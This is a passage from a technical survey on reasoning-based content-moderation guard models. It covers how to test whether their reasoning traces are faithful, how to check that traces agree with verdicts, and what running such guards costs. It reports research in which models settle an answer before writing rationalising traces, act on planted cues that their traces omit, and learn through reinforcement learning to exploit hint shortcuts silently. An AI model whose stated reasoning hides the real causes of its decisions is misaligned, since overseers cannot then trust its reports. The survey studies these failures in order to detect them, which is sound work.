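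Some verdicts may flip only because the guard's training included no empty traces. Fine-tuning lowered the Llama model's accuracy by 3.1 points when it ran without reasoning, which suggests that the missing trace itself reduced accuracy somewhat. To limit this effect, the developer can replace the trace with neutral text of the same length, as Mendi and Bent did, or use a guard trained to answer both with and without reasoning, like the mixed version from Sreedhar and colleagues.

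### When the trace records a first impression

Removing the reasoning trace shows whether the guard model's verdict would change without it, while replacing the trace shows whether the model bases its verdict on the trace's text. The two tests can give opposite results for the same model.

Suppose the gardening guard reacts to "Message me" and leans towards "unsafe". This leads it to write "A price makes this a sale", and it then produces the label that fits that sentence:

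post → first impression → trace → verdict

If the developer replaces the guard's trace with one in which two euros only covers the pot, the verdict changes to "safe", so the verdict does depend on the trace. But if the developer removes the trace, the guard still outputs "unsafe", as it did with its original trace. The original trace only recorded the verdict the guard would have given without it. A high flip rate when traces are replaced is therefore poor evidence that the guard's own reasoning determined its verdicts.

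A trace can also come after the decision and still describe it. Islam and colleagues designed LR-Guard, the faster successor to ARBITER, to produce its verdict from internal reasoning tokens that nobody can read. If someone asks for an explanation, a separate set of trained weights turns those tokens into text, which does not feed back into the decision. Changing the text would therefore give a flip rate of zero. The text could still be accurate, since it comes from the same internal states that the verdict depended on, but a developer would have to alter those states to check.

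Cutting the trace short shows roughly when the verdict is settled. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, stopped them at different points in their traces and made them answer. They also had another model read the text up to each point and report which answer, if any, the text had reached. On MMLU-Redux, whose questions mostly require recall, the models could often give their final answer from the start, well before the text indicated one. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose gradually over the trace.

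The team measured the difference in how the two kinds of accuracy rose during the trace. A value near zero means that the model's early answers and the visible text became more accurate together.

| Model | Recall questions | Graduate-level questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.505 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.334 | 0.185 |

Whether a model writes its reasoning after it has already settled on an answer therefore depends on the question as well as the model. If guards behave the same way, a plain offer of sale would resemble the recall questions, while a rule with several conditions would resemble the harder ones. A single flip rate over a whole benchmark would average over both kinds of case. Boppana and colleagues also found that changes of direction, such as backtracking, appeared almost exclusively in responses where the model's internal leaning shifted a lot. A guard that visibly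 reconsiders may therefore be revising its verdict, though nobody has checked this on guards.

### Reading the verdict before the trace

A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally at each token. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes a simple way to build one for yes-or-no questions. The researchers record the activations at the last token before the trace, average them separately for examples that end in "yes" and in "no", and subtract the "no" average from the "yes" average. The difference is a direction, and the probe scores a new example as closer to "yes" the more its activations point that way. An AUC well above 0.5 on new examples means the final answer is partly predictable before the model starts writing the trace.

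Research on tool use provides stronger evidence that such an early leaning can shape the trace. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could predict with a probe whether a model would call a tool, in some cases before the first reasoning token. When they shifted the activations along the direction the probe had found, between 7% and 79% of decisions changed, depending on the model and benchmark, and the models often wrote traces that rationalised the new decision. In these cases, the researchers' intervention caused both the decision and the justification.

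The pattern does not hold in the task where a model decides whether to speak or stay silent. Mendi and Bent placed probes a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the trace. The AUC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68, about the same as the 0.631 they got from the text alone, then rose to 0.976 at the end, where a probe may just be picking up the conclusion the model has already written.

The text-only baseline matters for guards too. A post that openly threatens someone is easy to classify, so a probe can predict the guard's verdict from almost any good representation of the post, whether or not that verdict is already determined. A harder test is whether the probe predicts the guard's mistakes. If it predicts "unsafe" for harmless posts that the guard later flags, it has probably detected the guard's leaning toward a verdict and not just the harmfulness of the content.

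### A flat probe and a rising probability

As further evidence, Na fitted a probe to GuardReasoner's activations at the verdict and applied it to an early and a middle token of the trace. The probe's average confidence in "harmful" was about 0.67 at both the early token and the verdict, so Na concludes that the verdict was fixed before the model wrote the trace. But the Apple team found that the probability of "unsafe" rose steadily through the trace, including for a model trained on GuardReasoner's data.

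The two results measure different things. The Apple team averaged the guard's own probability for the label, and only over false alarms. Na averaged the output of a separate classifier, called a probe. That average can stay flat while individual scores change. If one post goes from 0.97 to 0.37 and another from 0.37 to 0.97, the average is 0.67 both times. If Na's average covers only posts that the guard called harmful, the probe gives 0.67 at a point where the guard's own score is usually close to 1. In that case, the probe captures the verdict poorly, and its flat average is weak evidence of when the guard decided.

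A probe fitted at one position may also fail at another. Boppana and colleagues found that ordinary linear probes, which use the activations at a single token, performed near chance throughout the trace, while probes that combined activations from many tokens succeeded on the same models.

Both results could be right if the guard leans towards a verdict early and becomes more certain as it writes. The probe would then detect which verdict the guard leans towards, while the label probability would measure how strongly it leans. This would not explain the harmless prompt whose score went from 9% to 99%, because the verdict changed during the trace. But that example comes from the original Llama-3-8B, which had not been trained on traces that justify a known label.

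Probes inside a trace can also seem to detect a decision when they are only detecting the word the model is about to write. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) demonstrates this on a synthetic reasoning task. Two probes were placed just before a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, first named a wrong candidate, when it had not yet named the right one. The probe for the next candidate was correct 96.6% of the time, against 23.4% for guessing, while the probe for the final answer was correct 22.1% of the time, against 18.6% for guessing. The problem depends on the setting, since with another model on ordinary exam questions, the final answer was easier to read than the next mention. Guard traces use words such as "harmful" and "safe" throughout, so it is worth comparing the two probes there too.

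Reconciling the two results would require taking both measurements on the same guard and the same posts. At each position, researchers would fit a new probe, read the guard's own label probability, and report how often each matches the final verdict. The first position should be the last token before the trace, because Na's early token is already part of the trace.

### Planting a cue

Removing and replacing text shows whether the trace as a whole affects the verdict, but not whether it leaves out a reason. To test for omissions, the developer adds a detail that should be irrelevant, such as "Message me" at the end of a post on the gardening forum giving seedlings away. If the verdict changes to "unsafe" and the trace never mentions the phrase, the trace has left out a cause.

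The largest recent test of this kind used questions of opinion and judgement. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, gave 15 open-weight reasoning models information about a user's preferences. Sometimes it was a plain summary and sometimes raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the preference. It arrived either in the user's message or in the output of a tool. The team counted how often an answer followed the preference and how often the trace stated the decision to do so. The rate of silent influence is

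share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those whose traces state it)

If half the answers follow the cue and 40% of those have traces that state it, the rate is 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%.

All 15 models stated the decision less often when they had to infer the preference, or when it came from a tool output instead of a user message. The gap between user messages and tool outputs ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed this gap by at most 7 points. A second judge model found more stated decisions for every model, so the exact rates depend on the judge, but the main pattern held. A guard usually works on raw content, so moderation is probably closest to the conditions in which models stated the decision least often.

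A trace that omits a cue may still have affected the verdict. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) found that hints a trace doesn't mention can still change the answer by changing what the trace says. For example, "message me" might lead the guard to write that the member is looking for buyers, without mentioning the phrase, and that sentence might then lead to "unsafe". The paper also found that models mentioned hints much more often when they had more room to reason, up to 90% of the time in some settings. A guard with a tight token limit, or one whose traces have shrunk during reinforcement learning, may therefore omit a cue for lack of space.

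Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers can teach a model to use a cue without mentioning it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) studies this with arithmetic problems that come with a hint, which is correct 75% of the time in training. A model can get about 75% of the reward for correct answers by copying the hint, whatever it writes in its trace. The paper reports that four modified versions of reinforcement learning produced more faithful traces than the ordinary version. Moderation data can contain similar shortcuts. If three-quarters of the posts containing "Message me" are unsafe, a model rewarded for correct labels can learn to flag posts containing the phrase, and its reward is the same whether or not the trace cites it. The evidence so far comes from arithmetic, and nobody has measured how often a moderation model mentions a planted cue before and after reinforcement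 learning.

### Do the cited phrases matter?

ARBITER allows a more specific test, because it lists the phrases that make a prompt unsafe. Islam and colleagues took prompts that the guard had correctly called unsafe, deleted the listed phrases, and ran it again. They measured the average drop in the probability of "unsafe":

drop = average of (probability before deletion − probability after deletion)

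The table gives the average probabilities for guards tested on the same dataset they had learned from.

| Dataset | Original prompt | One phrase deleted | All phrases deleted | Total drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 0.99 | 0.542 | 0.192 | 0.808 |
| ToxicChat | 0.99 | 0.642 | 0.428 | 0.572 |
| WildGuardMix | 0.99 | 0.877 | 0.561 | 0.439 |

Across all nine combinations of training and test set, the total drop in the probability of "unsafe" was between 0.439 and 0.808, and it grew with every additional deletion. This is direct evidence that the verdicts depend on the cited words, which few other guard papers offer. On WildGuardMix, though, the guard still gave "unsafe" an average probability of 56% after all the cited words were deleted, so other parts of the prompt must have affected the verdict too.

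The test has no control that deletes other phrases of the same length, so part of the drop could come from making the prompt shorter or ungrammatical. Deleting the harmful words from a harmful prompt also tends to make it harmless, so any accurate guard should change its verdict. ARBITER learned to list phrases annotated as unsafe in the training data. A separate program that highlighted the same phrases would pass the test equally well, without using any information about how the guard decided.

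ARBITER also lists the phrases after its label, and the test does not alter the two hypotheses or the deliberation that come before the label. The test therefore supports the list as an account of what the guard responded to, but it does not show that the argument in the trace affected the verdict. It covered only correct "unsafe" verdicts. Testing false alarms would be informative, because the guard has mistaken harmless phrases for harmful ones, and a list of truly harmful words would not predict which phrases it cites.

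*NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2026) looks for the stated reasons inside the model instead of deleting them from the input. It extracts the concepts named in an explanation, checks whether each one appears in the activations or influences the prediction, and reports the share that pass. On questions that require an intermediate fact, it found the fact named in the explanation inside Gemma-2-27B for 69% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones. For a guard, the concept might be "offer of sale". Finding it in the activations would show that the guard had represented it, but to show that it affected the verdict, the developer would still have to suppress it and check whether the verdict changed.

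### Whether explanations help people predict the model

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues from results like these that traces alone are not enough for trustworthy interpretability. It recommends that researchers verify a trace's faithfulness before relying on it, but continue to use traces for communication and monitoring. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) takes a more favourable view, based on a different test. If an explanation reflects how a model decides, it should help an observer predict what the model will do with a slightly different input.

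The team gave 18 models yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and collected their answers and explanations. Five other models then predicted each model's answer to a similar case that differed in at most two features. They made one prediction with the explanation and one without it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

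The gain is the fraction by which explanations reduce the observers' error rate. If the observers are right 75% of the time without explanations and 82.5% with them, the gain is 0.075 / 0.25 = 30%. Over 7,000 pairs of cases, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%. Reasoning traces led to the same conclusion as explanations written for users.

This is good evidence that explanations carry useful information, but another model can supply most of it. With explanations from a different model that had given the same answer, the gain was still between 28% and 33%, depending on the model family. The model's own explanations added another 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Only this small advantage suggests that the explanations draw on information about the model's own decision process. An early result on one family of models also suggests that explanations may become more faithful during post-training, which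 includes reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning need not make them less faithful.

Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them. Most of the questions came from tables of personal or medical data. On the one dataset about moral dilemmas, which is probably the closest to content moderation, the average gain was only 6%.

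The method is easy to apply to a guard. A developer could remove the price from the seedlings post, leave "Message me" in place, and ask moderators to predict the guard's verdict. A moderator who had read "A price makes this a sale" in the trace would expect "safe". If the guard still returned "unsafe", the trace would have misled the moderator, even if it looked sensible.

### A worked example with 1,000 posts

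Suppose a developer wants to test three guards on the same 1,000 posts from the gardening forum, including many borderline sales. The developer would use the following procedure for each guard.

1. Run the guard once on every post and save the trace and verdict.
2. Generate one new trace per post, at the sampling temperature used in service, and record the new verdict.
3. Leave the trace empty and ask for the label. Repeat with neutral filler as long as the original trace.
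4. Keep the first half of the original trace and ask for the label.
5. Insert a trace that argues for the opposite verdict. Leave out any sentence that states the label, so that the guard cannot simply copy it.
6. Train a probe on other posts to predict the verdict from the last token before the trace, and apply it to these 1,000.

The numbers below are invented. Each is the number of posts on which the result differs from the saved verdict.

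| Test | Guard A | Guard B | Guard C |
|---|---|---|---|
| New trace | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Empty trace | 35 | 50 | 240 |
| Neutral filler | 35 | 55 | 250 |
| First half only | 30 | 40 | 130 |
| Opposite trace | 60 | 880 | 850 |
| Probe before the trace | 50 | 60 | 260 |

All three guards have a flip rate of 3% under resampling, about the level that Na found, but they use their traces differently. Guard A hardly responds to its trace, even when the trace supports the opposite verdict. Guard B follows whatever trace it receives, but its own traces nearly always lead to the verdict it would have given without one. Guard C also follows its trace, which changes its verdict on about a quarter of posts. Filler has the same effect as an empty trace, so the content of the trace matters, not just its length.

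The 30 flips under resampling are the baseline for the other tests. With 1,000 posts, a true rate of 3% would usually produce between 20 and 40 flips, so Guard A's 35 flips are not evidence that removing the trace had an effect. The developer should also check Guard C's 240 flips against the reference labels. If the trace corrected 190 verdicts and made 50 wrong, it raised accuracy by 14 points, but if it corrected 120 and made 120 wrong, the reasoning determined those verdicts without improving accuracy.

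Guard C still needs the cue test. Suppose it called 600 of the posts safe, and 90 of those verdicts change to "unsafe" when the developer adds "Message me" to each post. Adding "Have a good week" instead changes 18, so the cue itself accounts for about 72 of the changes. Only 15 of the 90 traces give the phrase as a reason, so in at least about 57 cases the phrase changed the verdict but the trace does not give it as a reason. The developer could then add correctly labelled giveaways containing "Message me" to the training data and repeat the test on new posts.

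## Checking that the reasoning follows the policy and agrees with the verdict

A developer can check policy grounding (whether the trace applies the right rule correctly) and trace–verdict consistency (whether the verdict follows from the trace) using only the policy, the post and the guard's output. Causal tests require rerunning the guard or reading its activations.

Suppose a member of the gardening forum offers a used greenhouse for 40 euros, and the guard writes:

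```
<reasoning>
The post asks 40 euros for a greenhouse. The rule forbids offers of
sale, so the post breaks it.
</reasoning>
{"verdict": "safe"}
```

Another member leaves free rhubarb plants by the gate for anyone to take:

```
<reasoning>
The member is giving plants away. The rule allows gifts, so the post
does not break it.
</reasoning>
{"verdict": "unsafe"}
```

Both traces apply the rule correctly, but neither verdict follows from its trace. The greenhouse output under-enforces the rule, and the rhubarb output over-enforces it. If the guard had instead based its reasoning on a made-up rule that every gift needs a photo, the verdict "unsafe" would follow from the trace, but the trace would fail the grounding check.

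In these examples, the trace is right and the verdict is wrong. ARBITER, however, sometimes reached the right verdict after a deliberation that did not favour it. A mismatch is therefore a good reason to send a post to a human reviewer, but not to reverse the verdict automatically.

### How training produces mismatches

A label reward does not penalise reasoning that disagrees with the verdict if the verdict is correct. Two papers from outside moderation report such disagreement in models trained with GRPO. *OS-Oracle* (2025) describes a model that judges whether actions on a computer screen are correct. During training, it sometimes gave reasons that supported an action and then judged the action wrong, so the developers added a reward for agreement between the reasoning and the verdict. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-thought Reinforcement Learning For Multi-modal Large Langauge Models* (2025)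 reports that ordinary GRPO made answers to multiple-choice questions more accurate but less consistent with the reasoning.

In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, supervised training on traces written to fit a known label produced about 7 points more consistency than a reward for the answer alone.

Mismatches between the reasoning and the verdict may be uncommon in moderation. Human annotators found them in 4% of outputs after ordinary GRPO in Mei and colleagues' study of hateful memes. At that rate, a platform that screens a million posts a day would still produce 40,000 contradictory records daily.

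### ConsisGuard's score and filter

Wang and colleagues designed ConsisGuard to reduce both kinds of mismatch. They measure consistency with two scores from a judge model, each from 1 to 10. If C is the policy, X the content, R the trace and Y the verdict, then

grounding = J₁(C, X, R)

entailment = J₂(R, Y)

consistency = λ × grounding + (1 − λ) × entailment

Entailment measures whether the verdict follows from the trace, and λ sets the balance between the two scores. Combining them into one number can hide a contradiction between the trace and the verdict. With λ at 0.5, a perfectly grounded trace (10) followed by a verdict that contradicts it (2) gets a 6, the same as an output that scores 6 on both. A developer who uses these scores should keep them separate.

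The entailment score also measures whether the trace identifies every type of harm. The judge's instructions reserve scores of 1 to 3 for a verdict that contradicts the trace. They also deduct 2 points for each type of harm that the trace misses, even though a trace that misses a second violation can still fully justify an "unsafe" verdict.

The team gave DeepSeek-R1 the correct labels and a policy of 25 risk categories and had it write reasoning traces. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on the examples whose combined score reached a threshold. Leaving grounding out of the filter lowered the 7B model's average F1 on prompts from 81.58 to 79.90, while leaving out entailment lowered it only to 80.88. One likely reason for the smaller drop is that DeepSeek-R1 rarely contradicts a label it has been given, so the entailment filter has little to remove.

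### Aligning the attention heads

Filtering improves the text the guard learns from, but the guard could still learn to write good traces and decide separately. Wang and colleagues therefore added a training step that acts on attention heads, the components of a language model that carry information from one token to another. They used causal tracing, which measures how much each component affects the output, to find one set of heads that matters for writing the trace and another that matters for the decision. Adding up the average activations in each set gives two vectors, v_R for reasoning and v_Y for the decision. Examples with high consistency scores supply fixed reference vectors, v_R* and v_Y*. The loss is

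L_heads = ‖v_R − v_R*‖² + ‖v_Y − v_Y*‖² + η × ‖(v_Y − v_R) − (v_Y* − v_R*)‖²

The first two terms pull each vector towards its reference. The last term, weighted by η, penalizes changes in the difference between the two vectors. If both vectors are one unit away from their references in the same direction, the last term is zero and the loss is 2. If they have moved in opposite directions, the last term adds 4η. The loss therefore penalizes the vectors more for drifting apart than for drifting together.

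The complete objective is

L = L_SFT + α × L_heads + γ × L_ref

L_SFT is the ordinary supervised loss, and L_ref penalises outputs that move away from those of a frozen copy of the fine-tuned guard. The weights α and γ set the strength of the two added terms.

Aligning these heads gave a higher F1 than aligning randomly chosen heads or the model's last layer, so the choice of heads seems to matter. But the loss only makes average activations resemble those from consistent examples, so the verdict on a particular post may still not depend on its trace.

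### What ConsisGuard gained

| 7B model | F1, prompts | F1, replies | Consistency, prompts | Consistency, replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 69.94 | 68.05 | 8.02 | 8.42 |
| Without the distilled traces | 75.90 | 77.85 | 9.13 | 9.30 |
| Without the attention-head step | 81.10 | 80.78 | 9.11 | 9.09 |
| Complete ConsisGuard | 81.58 | 81.65 | 9.39 | 9.41 |

The attention-head step added 0.5 points of F1 on prompts and 0.9 on replies, far less than the filtered traces did. Wang and colleagues also report that filtering reduced under- and over-enforcement and that the attention-head step reduced them further.

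ConsisGuard 7B scores slightly higher than GuardReasoner 8B, which averaged 80.82 on prompts and 81.22 on replies. However, when Wang and colleagues trained ConsisGuard on GuardReasoner's base model, Llama 3.1 8B, it averaged 80.59 and 80.86, slightly below GuardReasoner on both. The 7B model's lead therefore probably comes from its Qwen base model. ConsisGuard's method may still make traces more consistent, but there is little sign that it makes verdicts more accurate than GuardReasoner's method does.

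### Consistency as a training target

The team also replaced the attention-head step with two kinds of preference training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of outputs, and KTO uses single outputs marked good or bad.

| Training objective | F1, prompts | Consistency, prompts | F1, replies | Consistency, replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 80.69 | 9.65 | 80.88 | 9.71 |
| KTO | 77.30 | 9.30 | 76.28 | 9.46 |
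| ConsisGuard | 81.58 | 9.36 | 81.65 | 9.42 |

DPO produced the most consistent outputs but not the most accurate verdicts. KTO nearly matched ConsisGuard's consistency on prompts, but its F1 was more than 4 points lower. Consistent outputs can still be wrong because a verdict can follow from a mistaken trace. For example, a guard that wrote "Nothing here breaks a rule" and returned "safe" for every post would be fully consistent but would miss every violation.

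The exact size of DPO's lead over ConsisGuard is uncertain. DPO's consistency score is 0.29 higher on both prompts and replies, but the same base model scores 8.02 on prompts in one of the paper's comparisons and 8.39 in another, a larger difference than DPO's lead. On replies, the base model's two scores differ by only 0.08.

A developer would do better to treat consistency as a minimum requirement than as something to maximise. They can rule out versions of the model whose reasoning often contradicts their verdicts, then choose the most accurate of the rest.

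### Who checks the judge

Wang and colleagues report no human check of their judge, and they acknowledge that broader human validation would strengthen the results. *AdaGuard* includes a small check of a different judge. One annotator graded 82 traces as pass or fail on five criteria, and the team compared these grades with the judge's. The annotator and the judge agreed on whether the trace respected the policy's boundaries in 85% of cases. Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.82.

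That agreement is good evidence that the judge passes sound traces, but weak evidence that it catches unsound ones, because nearly all the traces passed. The reported accuracy and F1 imply that the annotator and the judge both passed 68 traces, both failed 2 and disagreed on 12. They therefore agreed on only 2 of the 14 traces that at least one of them failed. A developer could test directly whether the judge catches unsound traces by taking 100 good traces, replacing the real rule in each with an invented one, and counting how many the judge fails.

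### Testing grounding without a judge

In *RuleSafe-VL*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured grounding by checking whether models picked the same policy rules as experts. They split published platform policies into 93 small rules, and experts decided which ones applied to each of 2,166 image-text pairs. The best of ten models scored a macro-F1 of 69.3 at identifying those rules, and human experts scored 91.2. The models date from spring 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

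Another task tested whether models could identify how the rules in a policy affect one another, for example whether an exception overrides a ban. The best model scored 64.8 and the experts 86.7. GuardReasoner-VL 3B scored 6.6. LLaVAGuard 7B, another guard for images, scored 4.7, while a general model of the same size scored 25.6. LLaVAGuard had the highest score of all, however, at recognising rules about visible content. Neither guard was built to list relations between rules, so the scores may understate how well they apply exceptions in practice. But a guard with this weakness on the gardening forum might detect a product name and a price and fail to apply the rule that lets members discuss products they have used.

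Prompting models to reason first did not reliably help them decide whether they had enough information for a verdict. The change in macro-F1 ranged from −4.4 to +2.2 points.

Counting which rules a model cites is an easier audit. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave models the policy of the social network Bluesky, divided into 177 rules, and asked them to justify their verdicts with excerpts from it. On 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already moderated, Gemma 4 never cited 50.3% of the rules and Qwen3.5 never cited 47.5%. Some of those rules may not have applied to any of the posts, and a developer could test whether the models ever cite them by writing posts that break them. Because the models chose the excerpts after their verdicts, the counts show only how they justified the verdicts, not how they reached them.

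### HateXScore and mislabelled data

Hu and Lee (2026), in *HateXScore*, grade explanations of hate-speech verdicts on four components and average the results.

| Component | How it works |
|---|---|
| Conclusion | 1 if the explanation states whether the text is hateful |
| Quoted text | For a "hateful" verdict, the change in the probability of "hateful" after masking the quoted words |
| Target group | 1 if the explanation names a group on a chosen list of protected groups |
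| Agreement | 1 if the verdict fits the scores for quoted text and target group |

Suppose masking the quoted words lowers the probability of "hateful" from 0.95 to 0.25. The quoted-text score is then 0.70, above the 0.3 threshold that Hu and Lee use for agreement. If the explanation also states its conclusion and names the target, the total is (1 + 0.70 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.925. Computing the quoted-text score requires rerunning the model, much like the deletion test for ARBITER's cited phrases.

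HateXScore has better human validation than ConsisGuard's score. Three annotators graded 600 of GPT-4o's explanations on quoted text and target group. Their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.758 for quoted text and 0.731 for target group. Adding HateXScore as a fourth rater raised these to 0.783 and 0.746, so its grades agreed with theirs about as well as the annotators agreed with one another.

The metric can also help find wrong labels. When a model's verdict differed from the dataset's label and the explanation scored above 0.5, annotators sided with the model 74.8% of the time. When the explanation scored 0.5 or less, they sided with the label 77.3% of the time. For example, one post that called for hatred of white people was labeled "non-hateful", but the model's verdict was "hateful" and its explanation got the maximum score.

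A developer could use the score to decide which labels to review first. Changing every high-scoring case automatically would be a mistake, because about a quarter of the changes would go against the annotators' judgement. The annotators also saw the model's explanation, which may have swayed them. Some of these labels are matters of opinion, not errors. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that agreement in HateXplain, one of the datasets Hu and Lee used, was only 0.42 for labels and 0.49 for the words that support them, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

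A model can also get a high HateXScore while missing most hateful posts. With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o had the highest HateXScore of seven models on the HASOC dataset, at 0.933. Its F1 was 0.057, which together with its accuracy implies that it caught only about 3% of the hateful posts. The paper's printed formulas cap the score of an explanation for "non-hateful" at 0.75, so Hu and Lee's code apparently uses a different rule for these verdicts. Anyone using the metric for a guard model needs to decide how to score explanations of "safe" verdicts.

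### When a hidden cause passes both checks

A trace can be well grounded and consistent without being the reason for the guard's verdict. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* argues that a guard only restates a verdict that is already fixed. If so, the guard could get an excellent consistency score, because its restatement would always agree with the verdict.

The gardening guard that flags posts because they contain "Message me" passes both checks on the seedlings post, since its trace can include the price as evidence of a sale. A giveaway post with the same phrase isn't a sale. If the guard flags it, either the trace contains a false violation, which the grounding check can catch, or the trace contains no violation but the verdict is still "unsafe", which the consistency check can catch.

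Text checks can expose a hidden cause of a verdict, such as the phrase "Message me" in a post, only when it leads to a wrong verdict. When the phrase and the rule on sales lead to the same verdict, the developer needs a causal test. A useful audit set would include many posts for which likely shortcuts and the policy lead to different verdicts, such as giveaways that say "Message me" and sales that don't.

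## Using the model: when to reason and who reads the reasoning

Generating the reasoning trace takes up most of a reasoning guard's running time. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* timed two guards on one RTX A6000 GPU. GuardReasoner-VL-3B generated about 238 tokens per verdict and took 10.12 seconds. ResponseGuard, the 2-billion-parameter label-only guard, took 67.6 milliseconds, making it about 150 times faster. An image adds 88 milliseconds.

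At those speeds, a platform that checks a million posts a day would need 117 GPUs running around the clock for the reasoning guard and less than one for the label-only guard. The real gap is probably smaller, because the reasoning guard wrote only about 24 tokens a second, which is slow for a 3B model, and a server can process many posts together. Islam and colleagues timed ARBITER, their guard that argues both sides, on a faster H100 GPU. It took 9.8 seconds per prompt one at a time, but only 0.66 seconds of GPU time per prompt in batches of 50. Batching saves GPU time but doesn't shorten the wait for a verdict, since each batch took about 33 seconds to finish.

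### Screening a reply as it streams

Delay matters most when a guard checks a chatbot's replies. When a guard checks prompts, it reasons once, before the chatbot starts to answer. If a guard waits for the complete reply, either the user has already read any harmful text, or the user must wait for the chatbot to finish and then for the guard to reason.

ResponseGuard avoids this by running after every sentence. Each time, it reads the request and the reply so far, and it stops the chatbot if the probability of harm reaches a threshold. For a 20-sentence reply, the checks take 1.4 seconds in total, spread over the stream, while GuardReasoner-VL would need more than three minutes.

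With a threshold of 0.5, ResponseGuard interrupted 95.0% of harmful replies before they ended and withheld 87.7% of the harmful text. The median stop came 7% of the way into the reply. It also interrupted 28.5% of benign replies. If 100 of 10,000 replies are harmful, the guard would stop 95 of them along with about 2,800 benign ones, so only about 3% of its interruptions would be correct. Raising the threshold to 0.56 hardly changed the results on harmful replies (94.3% and 87.5%), but Na gives no rate of benign interruptions for that setting.

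Repeated checks make false alarms more likely. If each check has a probability p of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one in n checks is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a moderation model checks a reply after every sentence, and each check has a 3% chance of a false positive, a harmless ten-sentence reply has a 26% chance of being flagged, assuming the checks are independent. Real checks overlap, because each one rereads the earlier sentences, so the true figure would be lower. Developers should still set a streaming threshold using the false-positive rate on whole replies, which will be much higher than the rate on single checks.

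The early stops may also make the guard look better than it is. ResponseGuard reads the request, so a harmful request might lead it to stop almost any reply at the first sentence. Pairing harmful requests with polite refusals and counting how often the guard interrupts would show how much of the result depends on the reply.

### Four arrangements

Few operators need a reasoning trace for every item. The table compares four ways to use reasoning. The times come from different GPUs, so they are only roughly comparable.

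| Arrangement | Time to a verdict | What the text is |
|---|---|---|
| Always reason | 10.12 s (GuardReasoner-VL-3B) | Reasoning that the guard wrote before its verdict and may have used |
| Label everything, reason about uncertain cases | 67.6 ms, plus 10.12 s for each case sent on | The same, but only for the cases sent on |
| Verdict first, explanation on request | One token (YuFeng-XGuard) | A justification written after the verdict |
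| Hidden reasoning, text on request | 0.5 s, or 2.8 s with text (LR-Guard) | A reconstruction of another model's reasoning |

Reasoning every time makes sense when volumes are low and nobody is waiting, as in a nightly review of reported posts. Shorter traces also save time. NVIDIA's *Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B*, the documentation for a guard released in November 2025, describes training on one-sentence traces for this reason. An instruction in the prompt turns reasoning on or off. NVIDIA calls the mode without reasoning very effective for standard safety categories and recommends reasoning for complex or new policies. That advice fits the Llama results on unfamiliar rules better than the Gemma ones, although the released guard is built on Gemma. A developer should therefore test both modes on their own policy before choosing the slower one.

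### Sending uncertain cases on

ResponseGuard's scores are spread out enough to show which cases are doubtful. When it declined to judge the half of the cases it was least certain about, its error rate fell from 17.2% on all cases to 5.5% on the rest. The rate fell from 15.3% to 4.1% on text and from 20.1% to 8.4% on images.

The declined cases don't disappear, though. For the overall error rate to be 17.2%, ResponseGuard must have been wrong on about 28.9% of the half it declined. If the next stage is wrong on a share e of those cases, the whole system's error rate is

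(5.5% + e) / 2

A person or model with an error rate of 15% on these cases would bring the total down to about 10%. A reasoner with the same error rate on them as ResponseGuard would leave the total at 17.2% and use much more compute. Na did not run the second stage, so we don't know how large the gain would be. The earlier F1 scores give some reason to expect a gain on prompts with images, where GuardReasoner-VL did clearly better, but very little reason to expect one on replies.

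The share of cases sent on determines nearly all the cost. With the measured times, the average per case is

0.07 s + share × 10.12 s

Sending half the cases to the second stage takes an average of 5.1 seconds per case, only about twice as fast as always reasoning. Sending 10% takes 1.1 seconds. An operator could set the cut-off based on how many cases the second stage can handle.

Confident mistakes never reach the second stage. ResponseGuard was wrong on 5.5% of the half it kept, which is 2.75% of all cases. Sending on a small random sample of confident verdicts with the uncertain ones would at least show how common these mistakes are.

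OpenAI sorts by topic instead. In areas such as biology and self-harm, small classifiers with high recall flag relevant content, which is then reviewed by Safety Reasoner, the internal tool behind gpt-oss-safeguard. This works well if most traffic is plainly off topic. But the system misses any violation that either stage misses. If the classifier forwards 98% of violations and the reasoner identifies 90% of those, the system catches about 88%.

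In some cases, OpenAI also lets the user see an answer while Safety Reasoner is still checking it, and intervenes afterwards if necessary. This removes the wait, but any harmful text stays on screen until OpenAI intervenes. Even with these savings, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing power in some launches before October 2025. OpenAI often starts a launch with strict policies and heavy use of the reasoner, then adjusts the policies as it learns about the risks in practice.

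### Verdict first, explanation on request

*YuFeng-XGuard* describes a guard whose first output token names a risk category or "safe". The probability of that token is the confidence score, and the operator can set a separate threshold for each category. The operator can stop there or let the guard continue with an explanation, so explanations take compute only for the verdicts the operator wants explained.

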